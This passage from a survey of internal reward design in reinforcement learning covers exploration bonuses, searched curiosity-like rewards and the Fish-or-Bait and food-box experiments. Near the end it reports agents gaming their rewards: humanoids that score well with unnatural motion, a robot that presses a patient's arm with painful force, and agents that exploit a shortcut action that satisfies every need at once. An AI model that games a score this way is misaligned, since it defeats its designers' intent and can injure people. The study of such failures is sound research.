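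Jiang and colleagues' bound couldn't reveal this flaw, because it assumes that every action has been observed equally often. The criticism matters most for data from people or working systems, which tend to repeat a few actions and rarely try the rest. A model-error penalty is more selective, because it changes the agent's goal only where the model has been inaccurate.

### Penalties when the data are fixed

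Some agents learn from a fixed set of records and can't explore to remove their uncertainty until training is over. Such an agent should get a penalty for an action with little data behind it, whereas an agent that can explore would get a bonus.

Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, put this into the reward. Both train several neural networks to predict what actions do. MOPO then plans with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

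where r̂ is the predicted reward and u is the largest spread of outcomes that any of the networks predicts. MOReL instead checks how far the networks disagree. If the disagreement passes a threshold, the imagined run ends there with a large negative reward.

These penalties counter a planner's tendency to pick actions whose value it overestimates. Suppose the records cover ten tries each of 1,000 actions that succeed 30% of the time. One or two of these actions will probably show at least eight successes by luck. A planner that relies only on these records will choose one of them over a well-tested action that succeeds half the time.

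When only one action is doubtful, the same caution loses the agent a lot of reward. Suppose a safe action has succeeded in 50% of 10,000 tries, and another action has succeeded in eight of ten. A penalty of 1/√n lowers their scores to 0.49 and 0.484, so the agent takes the safe action. But if every success rate was equally likely beforehand, a Bayes-optimal agent would choose the other action, because its expected success rate is 75%, with only about a 3% chance that it is worse than the safe one.

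Both measures of uncertainty can also be inaccurate. MOPO's spread includes ordinary randomness, so it penalises a coin flip even when the model has the odds exactly right. MOReL's networks may all share a false assumption. Several copies of the bird's model would make the same wrong prediction about the dark room, so the disagreement would be small. The bird detected its error by comparing its predictions with what happened, but an agent with fixed data can do this only for situations in its records.

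The size of the penalty matters even for an agent that can still collect data. *Theoretically Guaranteed Policy Improvement Distilled from Model-Based Planning* steers such an agent towards situations that its model predicts well. A larger penalty reduced model error and made the results more stable, but too large a penalty lowered final performance because it kept the agent in too small a part of its environment. The designer of such an agent can try several penalty sizes and keep the best. A designer with only fixed records can't run the agent in the real environment to choose λ, and so can't solve the optimal reward problem by trial and error.

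## Experiments with short lifetimes

Most of the birds in the earlier experiments lived for 200,000 steps, so the time they spent learning had little effect on their scores. In a short life, learning takes up a large share of the steps that the designer counts, so a modest goal can be better than a richer one.

### Worms now or fish later

Sorg tested this in a 6 × 6 grid called Fish-or-Bait. The top right corner has an endless supply of worms, the bottom right corner has an endless supply of fish, and there are barriers to walk around. The agent can move in four directions, pick up a worm, or eat. To eat a fish, it has to carry a worm to the fish corner. It can hold only one worm, and it loses the worm if it eats on the way.

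The objective reward is 0.04 for a worm and 1 for a fish, added up over the agent's lifetime. An agent that stays in the worm corner can eat a worm on every step, earning 0.04 per step. A fishing trip takes at least 12 steps, even without the barriers: one to pick up the worm, five to reach the fish, one to eat and five to return. Fishing therefore earns at most 1/12, or about 0.083, per step, roughly twice as much as eating worms.

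The agent uses Q-learning with a table that starts at zero, a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, and it acts randomly 10% of the time. It observes its location, whether it has a worm, and its hunger level. It is satiated for one step after eating a fish, hungry for one step after eating a worm, and famished the rest of the time. An internal reward assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each hunger level. Sorg tried 39 values for each level, or 59,319 combinations, and repeated the search for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps in increments of 1,000.

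For comparison, Sorg also searched for the best constant to add to all three numbers in the objective reward at each lifetime. Adding a constant doesn't change which behaviour is best, but a negative one encourages exploration in the same way as high starting estimates. Singh and colleagues also describe this effect in an experiment with food boxes. The baseline is therefore stronger than a plain objective reward.

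In lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, both agents mostly ate worms, and the one with the best internal reward scored only slightly higher. That agent switched to fish at 26,000 steps, while the agent with the best version of the objective reward didn't switch until about 40,000. From then on both agents fished, but the one with the internal reward stayed about 450 points ahead, averaged over 200 runs. Catching 450 fish takes at least 5,400 steps.

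### Penalties for fish and for worms

The best internal reward changed with the lifetime in a way that the objective reward doesn't suggest:

| Lifetime in steps | Internal reward for a worm | Internal reward for a fish |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12,000 | Slightly positive | Zero |
| 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative |
| 26,000 and above | Strongly negative | Strongly positive |

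The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, so in shorter lives the reward for fish hardly matters. In lives of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, it could learn to fish but would have too little time left to make up for the worms it missed while learning, which are worth about 480 points. Fishing then earns at most 0.043 more per step than eating worms, so the agent would need at least 11,000 further steps to catch up. It would therefore break even at 23,000 steps or later, which fits the observed switch at 26,000.

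The penalty for fish keeps the agent from taking up fishing, which would not benefit it. A reward of zero would probably have worked nearly as well, since it also gives the agent no reason to fish.

In longer lifetimes, worms become a distraction. The agent has to carry a worm for many steps without eating it, but eating it brings an immediate reward, while the value of a distant fish takes much longer to learn. A penalty for eating worms removes this immediate incentive. The best version of the objective reward can't do this. With a constant of −0.05, for example, eating a worm brings −0.01 and any step without food brings −0.05, so eating the worm still gives the higher immediate reward.

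More random action delays the switch to fish. If the agent acts at random 10% of the time and picks evenly among its six actions, it has about a 15% chance of accidentally choosing to eat during ten steps of carrying a worm. If it acts at random 50% of the time, the chance is 58%. Sorg didn't retune the amount of random action for each lifetime, which weakens the comparison, because less random action might have given the agent with the objective reward some of the same gain.

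### A reward tuned for the wrong lifetime

The best rewards for lifetimes of 25,000 and 26,000 steps have opposite signs. Agents using either reward earn about the same in lifetimes near the switch, but further away an agent with the wrong one earns much less. In a life of 10,000 steps, an agent with the reward tuned for 26,000 earns almost nothing, because it avoids worms and hasn't learned to fish yet. With the reward tuned for 25,000, it could earn up to 400. In a life of 50,000 steps, an agent with that same reward earns at most 2,000 from worms, while one that fished from step 12,000 onwards could earn up to about 3,170.

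For a designer who is unsure of the lifetime but expects it to be long, underestimating it is the more serious mistake. An agent with the penalty for worms eventually does what the designer wants, because fishing is also the best long-run behaviour under the objective reward. An agent with the penalty for fish never does, and it falls further behind the longer it lives.

### Exploration bonuses in a five-state chain

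Sorg and colleagues tested the count-based bonuses and their own variance bonus in lives of 1,000 steps. The world was a row of five states. Action A moves the agent one state along the row, and pays 10 if the agent is already at the end. Action B pays 2 and sends the agent back to the start. With a probability of 0.2, each action has the other's effect. (The paper gives the rewards as 1 and 0.2, but its totals fit only the larger numbers.) The optimal policy is always to choose A, which earns

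$$0.8^5\times 10+0.2\times 2=3.677$$

per step, or 3,677 in a lifetime. B is tempting because it pays at once.

All the agents used mean-model planning, which ignores the value of learning. Sorg and colleagues tuned the size of each bonus separately for each of three priors and averaged the results over 500 runs.

| Bonus | Independent prior | One unknown slip probability per action | One unknown slip probability in total |
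|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,078 | 3,257 | 3,642 |
| 1/n | 3,430 | 3,642 | 3,645 |
| 1/√n | 3,462 | 3,642 | 3,645 |
| Variance | 3,465 | 3,637 | 3,645 |

With the independent prior, experience in one state provides no information about the others, and the bonuses closed 59% to 65% of the gap to the optimal policy. The standard errors were between 20 and 50, so the test doesn't show that any one bonus was better than the others. In the last column, the agent knew everything about the chain except one number, which it could learn in any state. It had little need to explore, and the bonuses added almost nothing.

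### One life in Hunt the Wumpus

Hunt the Wumpus distinguishes the bonuses much better, because exploring too much can kill the agent. The agent starts in a corner of a 4 × 4 cave. A monster, the wumpus, is in one of the other 15 squares, each of which has a 20% chance of containing a pit. Entering a square with the wumpus or a pit ends the game. The agent smells a stench next to the wumpus and feels a breeze next to a pit. It can turn left, turn right, move forward, or fire its only arrow in a straight line across the cave. Killing the wumpus gives a reward of 1, missing it ends the game with a reward of 0, and every other step gives a reward of -0.01.

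Each game has a new map, so the agent can't learn from dying. Every agent has the correct prior. The scores are averages over 500 games of at most 1,000 steps.

| Bonus | Best β found | Objective reward per game |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.266 |
| 1/n | 0.012 | 0.293 |
| 1/√n | 0.012 | 0.291 |
| Variance | 0.24 | 0.508 |

Without a bonus, the agent walks straight ahead until it feels a breeze, then usually fires towards the largest unexplored area. The best count-based bonuses barely changed this behaviour. Their small gain may be due to luck, since an average over 500 such games varies by about 0.02 by chance.

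Larger count-based bonuses made the agent spend most of its time on safe actions such as turning in circles. The agent receives the bonus for these actions even though it has nothing to learn from them. At β = 0.5, the 1/√n bonus for a turn exceeds the 0.01 penalty for a step until the agent has made that turn 2,500 times, and the game ends long before then. Moving forward or firing could end the game and cut off further bonuses, so turning looks like the better choice.

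The variance bonus is zero for turning, because the agent already knows the result. It rewards entering squares whose contents are uncertain, and is larger for an even chance than for a near certainty. If the only uncertainty were whether a square has a pit, the bonus at β = 0.24 would be 0.157 for a 31% chance of a pit and 0.118 for an 86% chance. The agent therefore prefers the square with the 31% chance, which is safer and has the larger bonus. The agent still explores a little too much, and sometimes looks for more pits after it has located the wumpus.

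Sorg and colleagues also tried BOSS, a method that draws several possible worlds from the agent's belief and plans as if the agent could choose among them. It scored 0.183. On the first step, the agent picked a world with the wumpus straight ahead, turned and fired.

### How far the proved bonuses are from the best ones

The variance bonus did well over a wide range of sizes, but these were far smaller than the size given by its theorem. The theorem's formula sets β to about 11 million for this game, which has 258 states and four actions, with γ = 0.9 and a failure chance of δ = 0.1. The best value found was 0.24. Kolter and Ng's formula for the 1/n bonus gives at least 2, more than 160 times the best value found for that bonus.

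Part of the difference arises because the theorem for the variance bonus allows for the worst case. It requires the agent to be optimistic about every action in every state at once, so the proof adds up the chances of failure for all of them and makes the bonus large enough to cover the total. A typical game involves only a few of these states, and the agent's estimates are rarely wrong by the maximum amount.

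The theorem's bound also doesn't depend on the length of the agent's life. In this game, with ε = 0.1, the bound is about a million bad steps, not counting logarithmic factors, so an agent could turn in circles for all 1,000 steps of its life without violating the guarantee.

### Agents that learn how much to explore

More recent work has used training to find out how much an agent should explore in a given lifetime. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, began with a two-armed bandit. One arm always gives a reward of 0. The other arm's average reward varies between lifetimes and is usually negative, with a mean of −1, but in some lifetimes it is the better arm.

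Suppose that a single pull reveals the second arm's average exactly. If the averages have a standard deviation of 1 across lives, the best agent never tries the arm in lives shorter than 14 pulls. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the arm is seldom the better one, and the threshold rises to 237 pulls. Noisy payments raise both thresholds, because the agent needs more pulls to judge the arm.

Lange and Sprekeler then trained neural networks with the memory-based method RL², and the networks' behaviour matched this theory. Close to the threshold, though, 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting points fell into two groups, one that explored and one that never did. So a search can settle on the wrong strategy even when the lifetime is set correctly.

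A pattern similar to the one in Fish-or-Bait appeared in a 6 × 6 maze with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, while the larger ones changed position from one life to the next and were harder to find. Agents trained for short lives walked straight to the small reward. With longer lives, they searched for the medium reward and eventually for the largest. When too little time remained to reach a large reward again, they went back to the small one. The agents did worse in lives longer or shorter than those they had trained for, and their performance fell further as the difference grew.

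*First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) trains two policies instead of building a fixed balance between exploration and exploitation into the agent. One explores for k episodes, and the other uses those observations to collect as much reward as it can in the remaining n − k. The first policy's training depends on how well the second does afterwards, so an exploratory episode can be useful even if it yields no reward.

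Zheng and colleagues got a similar change of behaviour from a learned internal reward. In one task, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, then to go straight back there. Count-based and curiosity bonuses kept encouraging it to go elsewhere after it had found the goal.

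In another of their tasks, object A is worth between −1 and 1 and object C between 0 and 0.5, and the values stay fixed for a lifetime. An episode spent on A earns 0 on average, compared with 0.25 for C. But an agent that has tried both can choose the better one from then on, which earns about 0.40 per episode on average. Rewards trained to maximise the return of each episode did worse than rewards trained on the whole lifetime, because within a single episode, trying A earns less on average than choosing C.

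Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained the rule by which an agent updates its policy, but did not change the reward. In one version, the rule received the fraction of training time used. Early in training, it made the agent quick to favour actions that had gone better than expected and slow to abandon those that had gone worse. By the end, it did the opposite. A second version also received the total training time, and its agents acted more randomly for longer when they had more time. At every training length tested, they beat agents whose rule had no information about time.

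Jackson and colleagues judged agents only by their performance at the end of training, so rewards missed earlier did not lower their scores, unlike missed worms in Fish-or-Bait. Their result also depended on the search method. An evolutionary search, which tested each rule over a full training run, found rules that adapted to the time available, but a gradient method that looked only a few updates ahead did not. Zheng and colleagues also used gradients over short stretches, but they added an estimate of the reward still to come in the agent's life and found this crucial for learning to explore across episodes.

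## Searches that arrive at curiosity-like rewards

In Fish-or-Bait, the candidate rewards depended only on the agent's level of hunger. Other searches have included a wider range of candidates, such as rewards for handling objects or going somewhere new. The designer doesn't value these behaviors, and the search scores candidates only by what the designer values, but the winning candidate often rewards them.

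### Boxes that hold food

Singh, Lewis and Barto reported an early example in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), and Singh and colleagues published the full results a year later. The agent's world is a 6 × 6 grid that barriers divide into four rooms. Two boxes occupy two of the four corners, which gives six possible arrangements. The boxes stay put during an agent's life but can move between lives.

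A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent has to eat during that step because the food escapes once the box is fully open. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step, and closing refills it with food.

The objective reward is 1 per meal. The agent uses Q-learning and observes its location, its hunger and the state of both boxes. A candidate reward assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and box states, regardless of the agent's location. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 candidates and scored each one using the learning rate and rate of random actions that worked best for it. This makes the comparison fairer than comparisons that left these settings fixed.

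They ran two versions. In the first, a life lasted 10,000 steps and there was food from the start. In the second, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. The best rewards found were:

| Situation | Food throughout | Food only in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open and the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
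| Hungry, one box half-open and the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open and the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In the second version, a hungry agent loses 0.05 on most steps but only 0.01 when a box is half-open. Opening a box is therefore worth 0.04, even during the 10,000 steps when it is empty. A meal is worth 0.35 to 0.55 by the same measure, so opening a box is worth roughly a tenth as much.

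The best reward that depended only on eating gave 0.5 for a meal and −0.01 for every other step. During the first half of life, an agent with this reward loses 0.01 at every step, so it has no lasting reason to prefer opening boxes to any other action. When food appears, it still has to learn that opening boxes leads to meals. An agent with the best reward overall already knows how to reach and open the boxes, and only has to learn to eat the food. That agent ate at a nearly constant rate from step 10,000 onwards, while the first agent's rate was still rising.

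The size of the extra reward matters. Some candidate rewards made the agent keep both boxes open even more of the time, but it then neglected to eat.

Potential-based shaping couldn't have had the same effect, because it only changes a Q-learning agent's initial estimates, and Singh and colleagues point out that learning gradually erases such a change. Initially high estimates for opening boxes would have to last through 10,000 steps of experience with empty ones, while the reward for opening a box doesn't diminish.

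### Should the agent wait or walk?

Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, repeated the version with food available throughout, using a slightly different learning algorithm. Agents with a simple hand-written reward for eating ate 11,847 meals, and those with the best of the 54,000 rewards ate 13,374. If these totals cover all 30 runs, that is about 395 and 446 meals per life, a gain of 13%. Agents with a reward that Dabney and Barto found by a gradient method ate 13,833. The benefit is therefore modest when food is available from the start.

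They also disputed what the agent ought to do. According to Singh and colleagues, running back and forth between the boxes earns more in most of the worlds than staying at one. Dabney and Barto argued that staying is optimal, because a box will probably close before the agent can reach the other one. (They put the probability at 0.684, but their formula and distances give 0.573.)

That probability doesn't settle the question, because a few long waits raise the average. More than half of open boxes close within seven steps, but the average time to close is ten. If moves never failed, an agent that stayed at one box would need 12 steps per meal. An agent that alternated between boxes would need about 9.5 steps with the boxes five steps apart, 10.7 at seven steps and 12.9 at ten. With Dabney and Barto's distances, alternating is then better in three of the six worlds and staying in the other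 three.

The search has to choose one reward for all six worlds, and averaging can favour a reward that works very well in only some of them. Dabney and Barto's gradient method found a reward that had the highest total even though agents using it learned very quickly in some worlds and hardly at all in others.

### Why finding out pays across many worlds

A reward fixed at birth can encode only what stays true from one life to the next. Food is always in boxes, so a reward for opening boxes helps in every world, but the boxes' locations change, so the agent has to learn them. Singh and colleagues designed the experiment with this division between reward and learning in mind.

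When even the useful object or place changes between lives, an internal reward can store only a habit of finding out which one is useful. Suppose food is in one of four corners and stays there for the agent's whole life, and the agent visits one corner per trip. The first of three agents has a large bonus for one particular corner and always goes there. The second has no bonus and picks corners at random until it finds the food, then keeps returning to it. The third also keeps returning to the food once it finds it, but while picking corners it has a bonus for those it hasn't tried.

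| Trips in a life | Meals with a bonus for one corner | Meals with no bonus | Meals with a bonus for untried corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 997 | 998.5 |

A search that scores internal rewards only by meals eaten would pick the bonus for untried corners, even though exploration is not part of the score. In a life of ten trips, an agent with this bonus eats 19% more meals than one without it. The advantage disappears in a life of one trip, which leaves no time to use what the agent learns, and is negligible in a life of 1,000 trips, because random wandering finds the food soon enough. If the food were in the same corner in every life, a bonus for that corner would earn 10 meals in ten trips, more than the bonus for untried corners would.

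A reward also encodes such a habit compactly. The box rewards consist of seven numbers, while the agent's table has at least 864 entries (36 locations × 4 combinations of open and closed boxes × 6 actions), and the right entries depend on where the boxes are.

### Genetic programming in a world with water

The 2009 paper included a second world, Hungry-Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The objective reward counts only the steps on which the agent has just eaten. But the agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and after it drinks, its thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards based on hunger and thirst. Every candidate that beat the best reward for only eating also penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and only a narrow range around it helped. With a larger penalty, the agent drank too much and ate too little.

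In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) searched for rewards in the same world using genetic programming, which keeps the better programs in a population and alters them to make new ones. Each program computed a reward from the agent's hunger and thirst. The best one beat the winner of the 3,240, probably because it wasn't restricted to a fixed list of values. Programs that could also use the agent's position did slightly better still, although this search was behind for the first ten generations or so. Adding two or four meaningless random inputs slowed progress only a little.

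This shows that a search can pick out the relevant facts from a longer list. It provides little evidence about curiosity, because the inputs did not record where the agent had been, so no program could compute novelty. Niekum also tested the rewards only on other layouts of the same world.

Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, expect such searches to be most useful in varied environments, in changing environments and for agents with short lives. A bibliographer's note on their paper describes the gains as slight in an unchanging world and larger when the world changed or lives were short, which fits the example with four corners.

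### Programs that compute curiosity

In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched over programs that turn an agent's experience into a bonus. Each program had at most seven operations and could use building blocks such as neural networks, memory buffers and comparisons with similar past states. After removing duplicates and obviously broken programs, they had about 52,000 left and tested half of them in a small grid world.

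They scored each program by how many different squares the agent visited. This made exploration the objective, so this stage can't show that curiosity emerges from a search for something else. It does show what kind of bonus produces exploration. The best program was an unexpected one called FAST, which had only five operations, and 13 of the top 16 programs were variants of it.

FAST trains a network to predict the agent's action from the state that follows it. It then compares the network's predictions for the states before and after each step, and gives the agent a large bonus when they differ. Since the network in effect learns to imitate the agent, this rewards the agent for moving between places where it tends to behave differently. The bonus made the agent explore widely, even though it doesn't reward novelty in any obvious sense.

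The next stage is better evidence of emergence. Alet and colleagues took a curiosity program from a preliminary search and looked for a formula to combine its bonus iₜ with the objective reward rₜ. They scored these formulas on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with its own reward. The best of 2,500 candidates was

$$\hat r_t=\frac{(1+i_t-t/T)\,i_t+(t/T)\,r_t}{1+i_t},$$

where t is the current step and T the length of the agent's life. At the start, this equals iₜ, so the agent is purely curious. At the end, with a bonus of 0.1, it is 0.91 times the objective reward plus 0.009. A designer might well have chosen this schedule by hand, but here it came from a search that scored landings.

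Over 90% of the programs that clearly did well in the grid world also did well in Lunar Lander and in Acrobot, the task with the swinging two-part arm. They transferred even though the grid-world agent received images and the agents in the other two tasks received lists of numbers. Alet and colleagues then tried the top 16 programs on two simulated walking robots, with two runs per program. The ranges below show one standard deviation around the average.

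| Bonus | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random numbers | −95 to −40 | 319 to 525 |
| Programs found by the search | 68 to 80 | 589 to 651 |
| Three published curiosity methods | 67 to 99 | 628 to 693 |

The first row is a weak baseline. Every agent used the Lunar Lander formula, so an agent with a bonus of zero received the objective reward multiplied by t/T, which is close to zero early in life. The table doesn't show how an agent with the ordinary objective reward would have performed.

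### Rewards learned from the raw history

Zheng and colleagues come closest to a search without built-in curiosity. Their reward network took as input only the raw history of the agent's life (states, actions, objective rewards and the ends of episodes), with no visit counts or measure of surprise.

Even so, the network learned to send agents to unvisited places until they found the invisible goal. In the task with objects of uncertain value, it learned to discourage the agent from touching object B, which was never worth anything. It encouraged the agent to visit A and C in either order, and then favoured whichever had turned out better.

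Two further tasks produced other kinds of reward. In one, the agent needed a key to open any of three boxes, and the key itself was worth nothing. The positions changed in every episode, giving more than three billion possible states. Agents with the objective reward never learned to open a box. The network that produced the learned reward had learned that the key always comes first, and agents with that reward came close to the best possible exploration.

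In the other task, two objects swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before the swap, the learned reward turned negative for the behaviour that was currently best. This made the agent less committed to that behaviour, so it adapted faster after the swap. A novelty bonus would not have warned the agent, because nothing new had happened yet.

The rewards also worked for agents with different actions and a different learning algorithm. But Zheng and colleagues tested them only in small grid worlds, each designed to make a particular kind of knowledge useful. The worlds where the network discovered how to explore were designed to make exploring worthwhile.

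### Language models that write the rewards

Recent searches often use a language model to propose the candidates. The model receives a description of the task, and often the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions. The search trains an agent with each one and returns the results to the model so it can revise the functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots.

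In one example, a robot arm had to press a button. The model generated eight rewards, and the agents trained with them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. The best reward had separate terms for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred. Most rewards from these methods are weighted sums like this one, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

These are explicit subgoals. The model can work out the steps of the task from the description, so it doesn't need a general habit of seeking information. Each search also usually covers one task rather than many environments. Some searches start from human work. For example, *EvoNav* (2026), which evolves rewards for robot navigation, gives the model a simplified reward derived from an existing system.

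The gains depend on the score measuring the intended behavior. On two tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained agents got more than 75% of the benchmark's reward. Two of the paper's authors watched the videos and judged all nine unnatural. Another robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

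### Is it curiosity or a disguised subgoal?

Singh and colleagues describe the box reward as an intrinsic reward for play and manipulation that emerged from the search. The search determined the reward's sign and size, and could have produced a penalty for opening boxes instead. But the researchers had allowed the reward to depend on the state of the boxes, partly so that it could encourage the agent to play with them, and they chose the candidate values after some experience with this world.

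This reward is also probably not curiosity. A curious agent loses interest in something once it has nothing left to learn from it, but this agent gets the same reward for opening a box the thousandth time as the first. Opening the box is a necessary step towards every meal, so the reward looks more like the bonus for taking the queen in chess, as does the penalty for thirst.

The search in the foraging world gave the recency bonus a far larger weight than eating. This is a better example of a search arriving at curiosity, because the bonus doesn't refer to food or to any particular place. But Singh and colleagues included it among the candidates because they expected exploration to help. Zheng and colleagues' network is the best example, though even there the same method produced curiosity about a hidden goal but a plain subgoal for the key, depending on what stayed constant between lives.

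Singh and colleagues don't think there is a sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. In their view, every reward that evolution has built in is only a predictor of reproductive success. Sex predicts it more directly than childhood play does, and people call a reward intrinsic when the connection is remote. Searches also find direct rewards. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) simulated a population whose members inherited their reward functions with small mutations and had more children if they kept up their energy, and positive rewards for food evolved.

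This is a reasonable way to name these rewards, but a designer still needs to know whether a reward will help in a new task. A subgoal helps only if the new task has the same steps.

### A recent test of transfer

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested this with a search whose methods and predictions were public before it began. The candidate rewards depended on four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and changing the state of a door or box. Each event satisfied a need, much as eating satisfies hunger. The search set how much reward this gave and how quickly the need returned, and it could also penalize an event.

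The search used two tasks in which the agent must find a key and open a door. The winning reward gives 0.24 for the first drop in an episode, 0.16 for the first pickup and 0.10 for the first change to a door or box. Only the need for new views recurs. Metoyer then compared this reward with others on the same tasks and on KeyCorridor, which the search had not used. The scores are success rates averaged over all of training, with 20 runs each.

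| Reward added to the objective | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (new task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Bonus for novelty within an episode | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Best reward from the main search | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Best reward from random sampling | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Earlier hand-designed reward | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

The winning reward resembles novelty-seeking in that the agent receives it for new views, and for a pickup, a drop or a door change only the first time in each episode. But a pure novelty bonus did far worse, so most of the benefit seems to come from the choice of events. Picking up a key and opening a door are steps in all three tasks. Dropping things is also useful in UnlockPickup, where the agent can carry only one object and has to put the key down before it can pick up the target box.

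The transfer probably worked because the new task has the same kind of steps. The hand-designed reward did better there. On this task, it rewarded only exploring, picking up the key and opening the locked door, and the need to open that door kept growing until the agent did so. The experiment didn't test these differences separately. KeyCorridor has several doors, and Metoyer suggests that the agent may use up the searched reward on the wrong one, though this is untested.

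Random sampling did about as well as the main search on the two training tasks. Metoyer's explanation is that only four choices matter: whether pickups and door changes each earn a positive reward, and whether each of those needs stays satisfied. About one random candidate in 16 gets all four right, or seven or eight of the 120 tried. If this explanation is correct, the person who picked the four events had solved most of the problem before the search began.

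Metoyer also retrained agents on DoorKey with an extra action that instantly satisfied every need. The average score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 for agents with no added reward. Using the action once earns all the reward the agent would have earned from its first pickup, drop and door change, so it loses its incentive to handle the key. Because the need for new views returns, using the action again still earns a little reward. The action did not exist during the search, so the search could not reject a reward that encouraged its use.

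## Internal rewards in large systems

Most of the experiments so far used small grids, where an agent can keep a count for every action in every state. An agent can't do this in larger problems. Twenty-six numbers describe the state and action of Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot. Even if each number could take only ten values, a table would need 10²⁶ counts, as Houthooft, Chen and colleagues point out in *VIME* (2016).

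### Curiosity without a table of counts

Houthooft and colleagues replaced the counts with a neural network that predicts the robot's next state. The network stores a mean and a spread for each of its weights, and these make up its belief q about how the world works. After every step, the agent estimates how far the new observation would shift that belief and adds the shift to its reward:

$$r' = r+\eta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[q_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_{\text{old}}\bigr].$$

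The KL divergence, D_KL, is zero when the belief doesn't change. If a weight has a spread of 1 and its mean moves by 0.5, that weight adds 0.5²/2 = 0.125 to the divergence. The bonus approximates the information gain that Caron and colleagues later analysed.

The main tests used three tasks that give a reward only for success: reaching the goal in Mountain Car, swinging a pole upright, and making a simulated cheetah run a set distance. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their controls almost never reached the goal, and agents with a bonus for prediction error also did poorly. Agents with the information-gain bonus reached it in most cases. The bonus was redundant in an easier task, where the objective reward guided the agent directly to the best policy. When the bonus's weight η was too large, the agent explored so much that it did worse on the task, but a wide range of weights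 worked.

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, identify a problem with adding up exploration bonuses along a path. Suppose one action leads to a single reward with variance σ², and another leads to ten independent rewards with variance σ²/10 each. After n tries of each action, the agent is equally uncertain about their totals, because the ten variances add up to σ². But a bonus is usually proportional to the standard deviation. Ten bonuses of σ/√(10n) add up to about 3.2σ/√n, while the first action gets σ/√n. The agent has to try the second action ten times as often before the bonuses match, even if it is worse.

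Their remedy is to pass variances back along the path and take the square root only at the end:

$$u(s,a)=\nu(s,a)+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[u(s',a')].$$

Here ν is the local uncertainty, which is roughly inversely proportional to the number of tries. The agent then picks the action with the highest Q + βζ√u, where ζ is a fresh random number for each action. When this rule replaced occasional random actions in DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, it raised the score in 51 of 57 Atari games.

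That result is often filed under exploration bonuses, but the agent's reward stayed the same. O'Donoghue and colleagues also trained a DQN agent that did receive a bonus in its reward, based on the same local uncertainty:

| Agent | Median score, as % of a human expert's | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79 | 21 |
| DQN with the bonus in its reward | 77 | 24 |
| DQN with the new action rule, one-step updates | 95 | 26 |
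| DQN with the new action rule, 150-step updates | 126 | 35 |

Adding the bonus to the reward made almost no difference to the median. The uncertainty estimates helped mainly when the agent used them to choose actions.

### Beyond Montezuma's Revenge

Much of the enthusiasm for bonuses came from one Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) checked whether the gains there carried over to the other games. They tested several bonuses on one strong learning agent, Rainbow, and kept its other settings fixed.

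Two of the bonuses used pseudo-counts, which replace a table of visits with a model that assigns a probability to each screen. Let ρ be the probability before the agent sees a screen and ρ′ the probability after the model has trained on it once more. The pseudo-count and the bonus are

$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho},\qquad \text{bonus}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat N}}.$$

If one more look raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.0199, the pseudo-count and the bonus are both about 1. If it raises the probability only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99 and the bonus is 0.1. A third method, random network distillation (RND), trains one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The bonus is the size of the imitation error, which is large on unfamiliar screens.

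In Montezuma's Revenge, all three agents with bonuses averaged close to 5,000 points, while an agent that explored with random actions scored almost no points. In six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the bonuses brought no visible improvement, and in one of them, Gravitar, random actions did clearly better. Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped in a few and did roughly as much harm in others.

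Taïga and colleagues then retuned two of the bonuses on five easier games, which helped on those games but not on the rest. Training for a billion frames instead of 200 million didn't help on the hard games either. The most consistent improvement came from a method that adds noise to the network's weights and doesn't change the reward.

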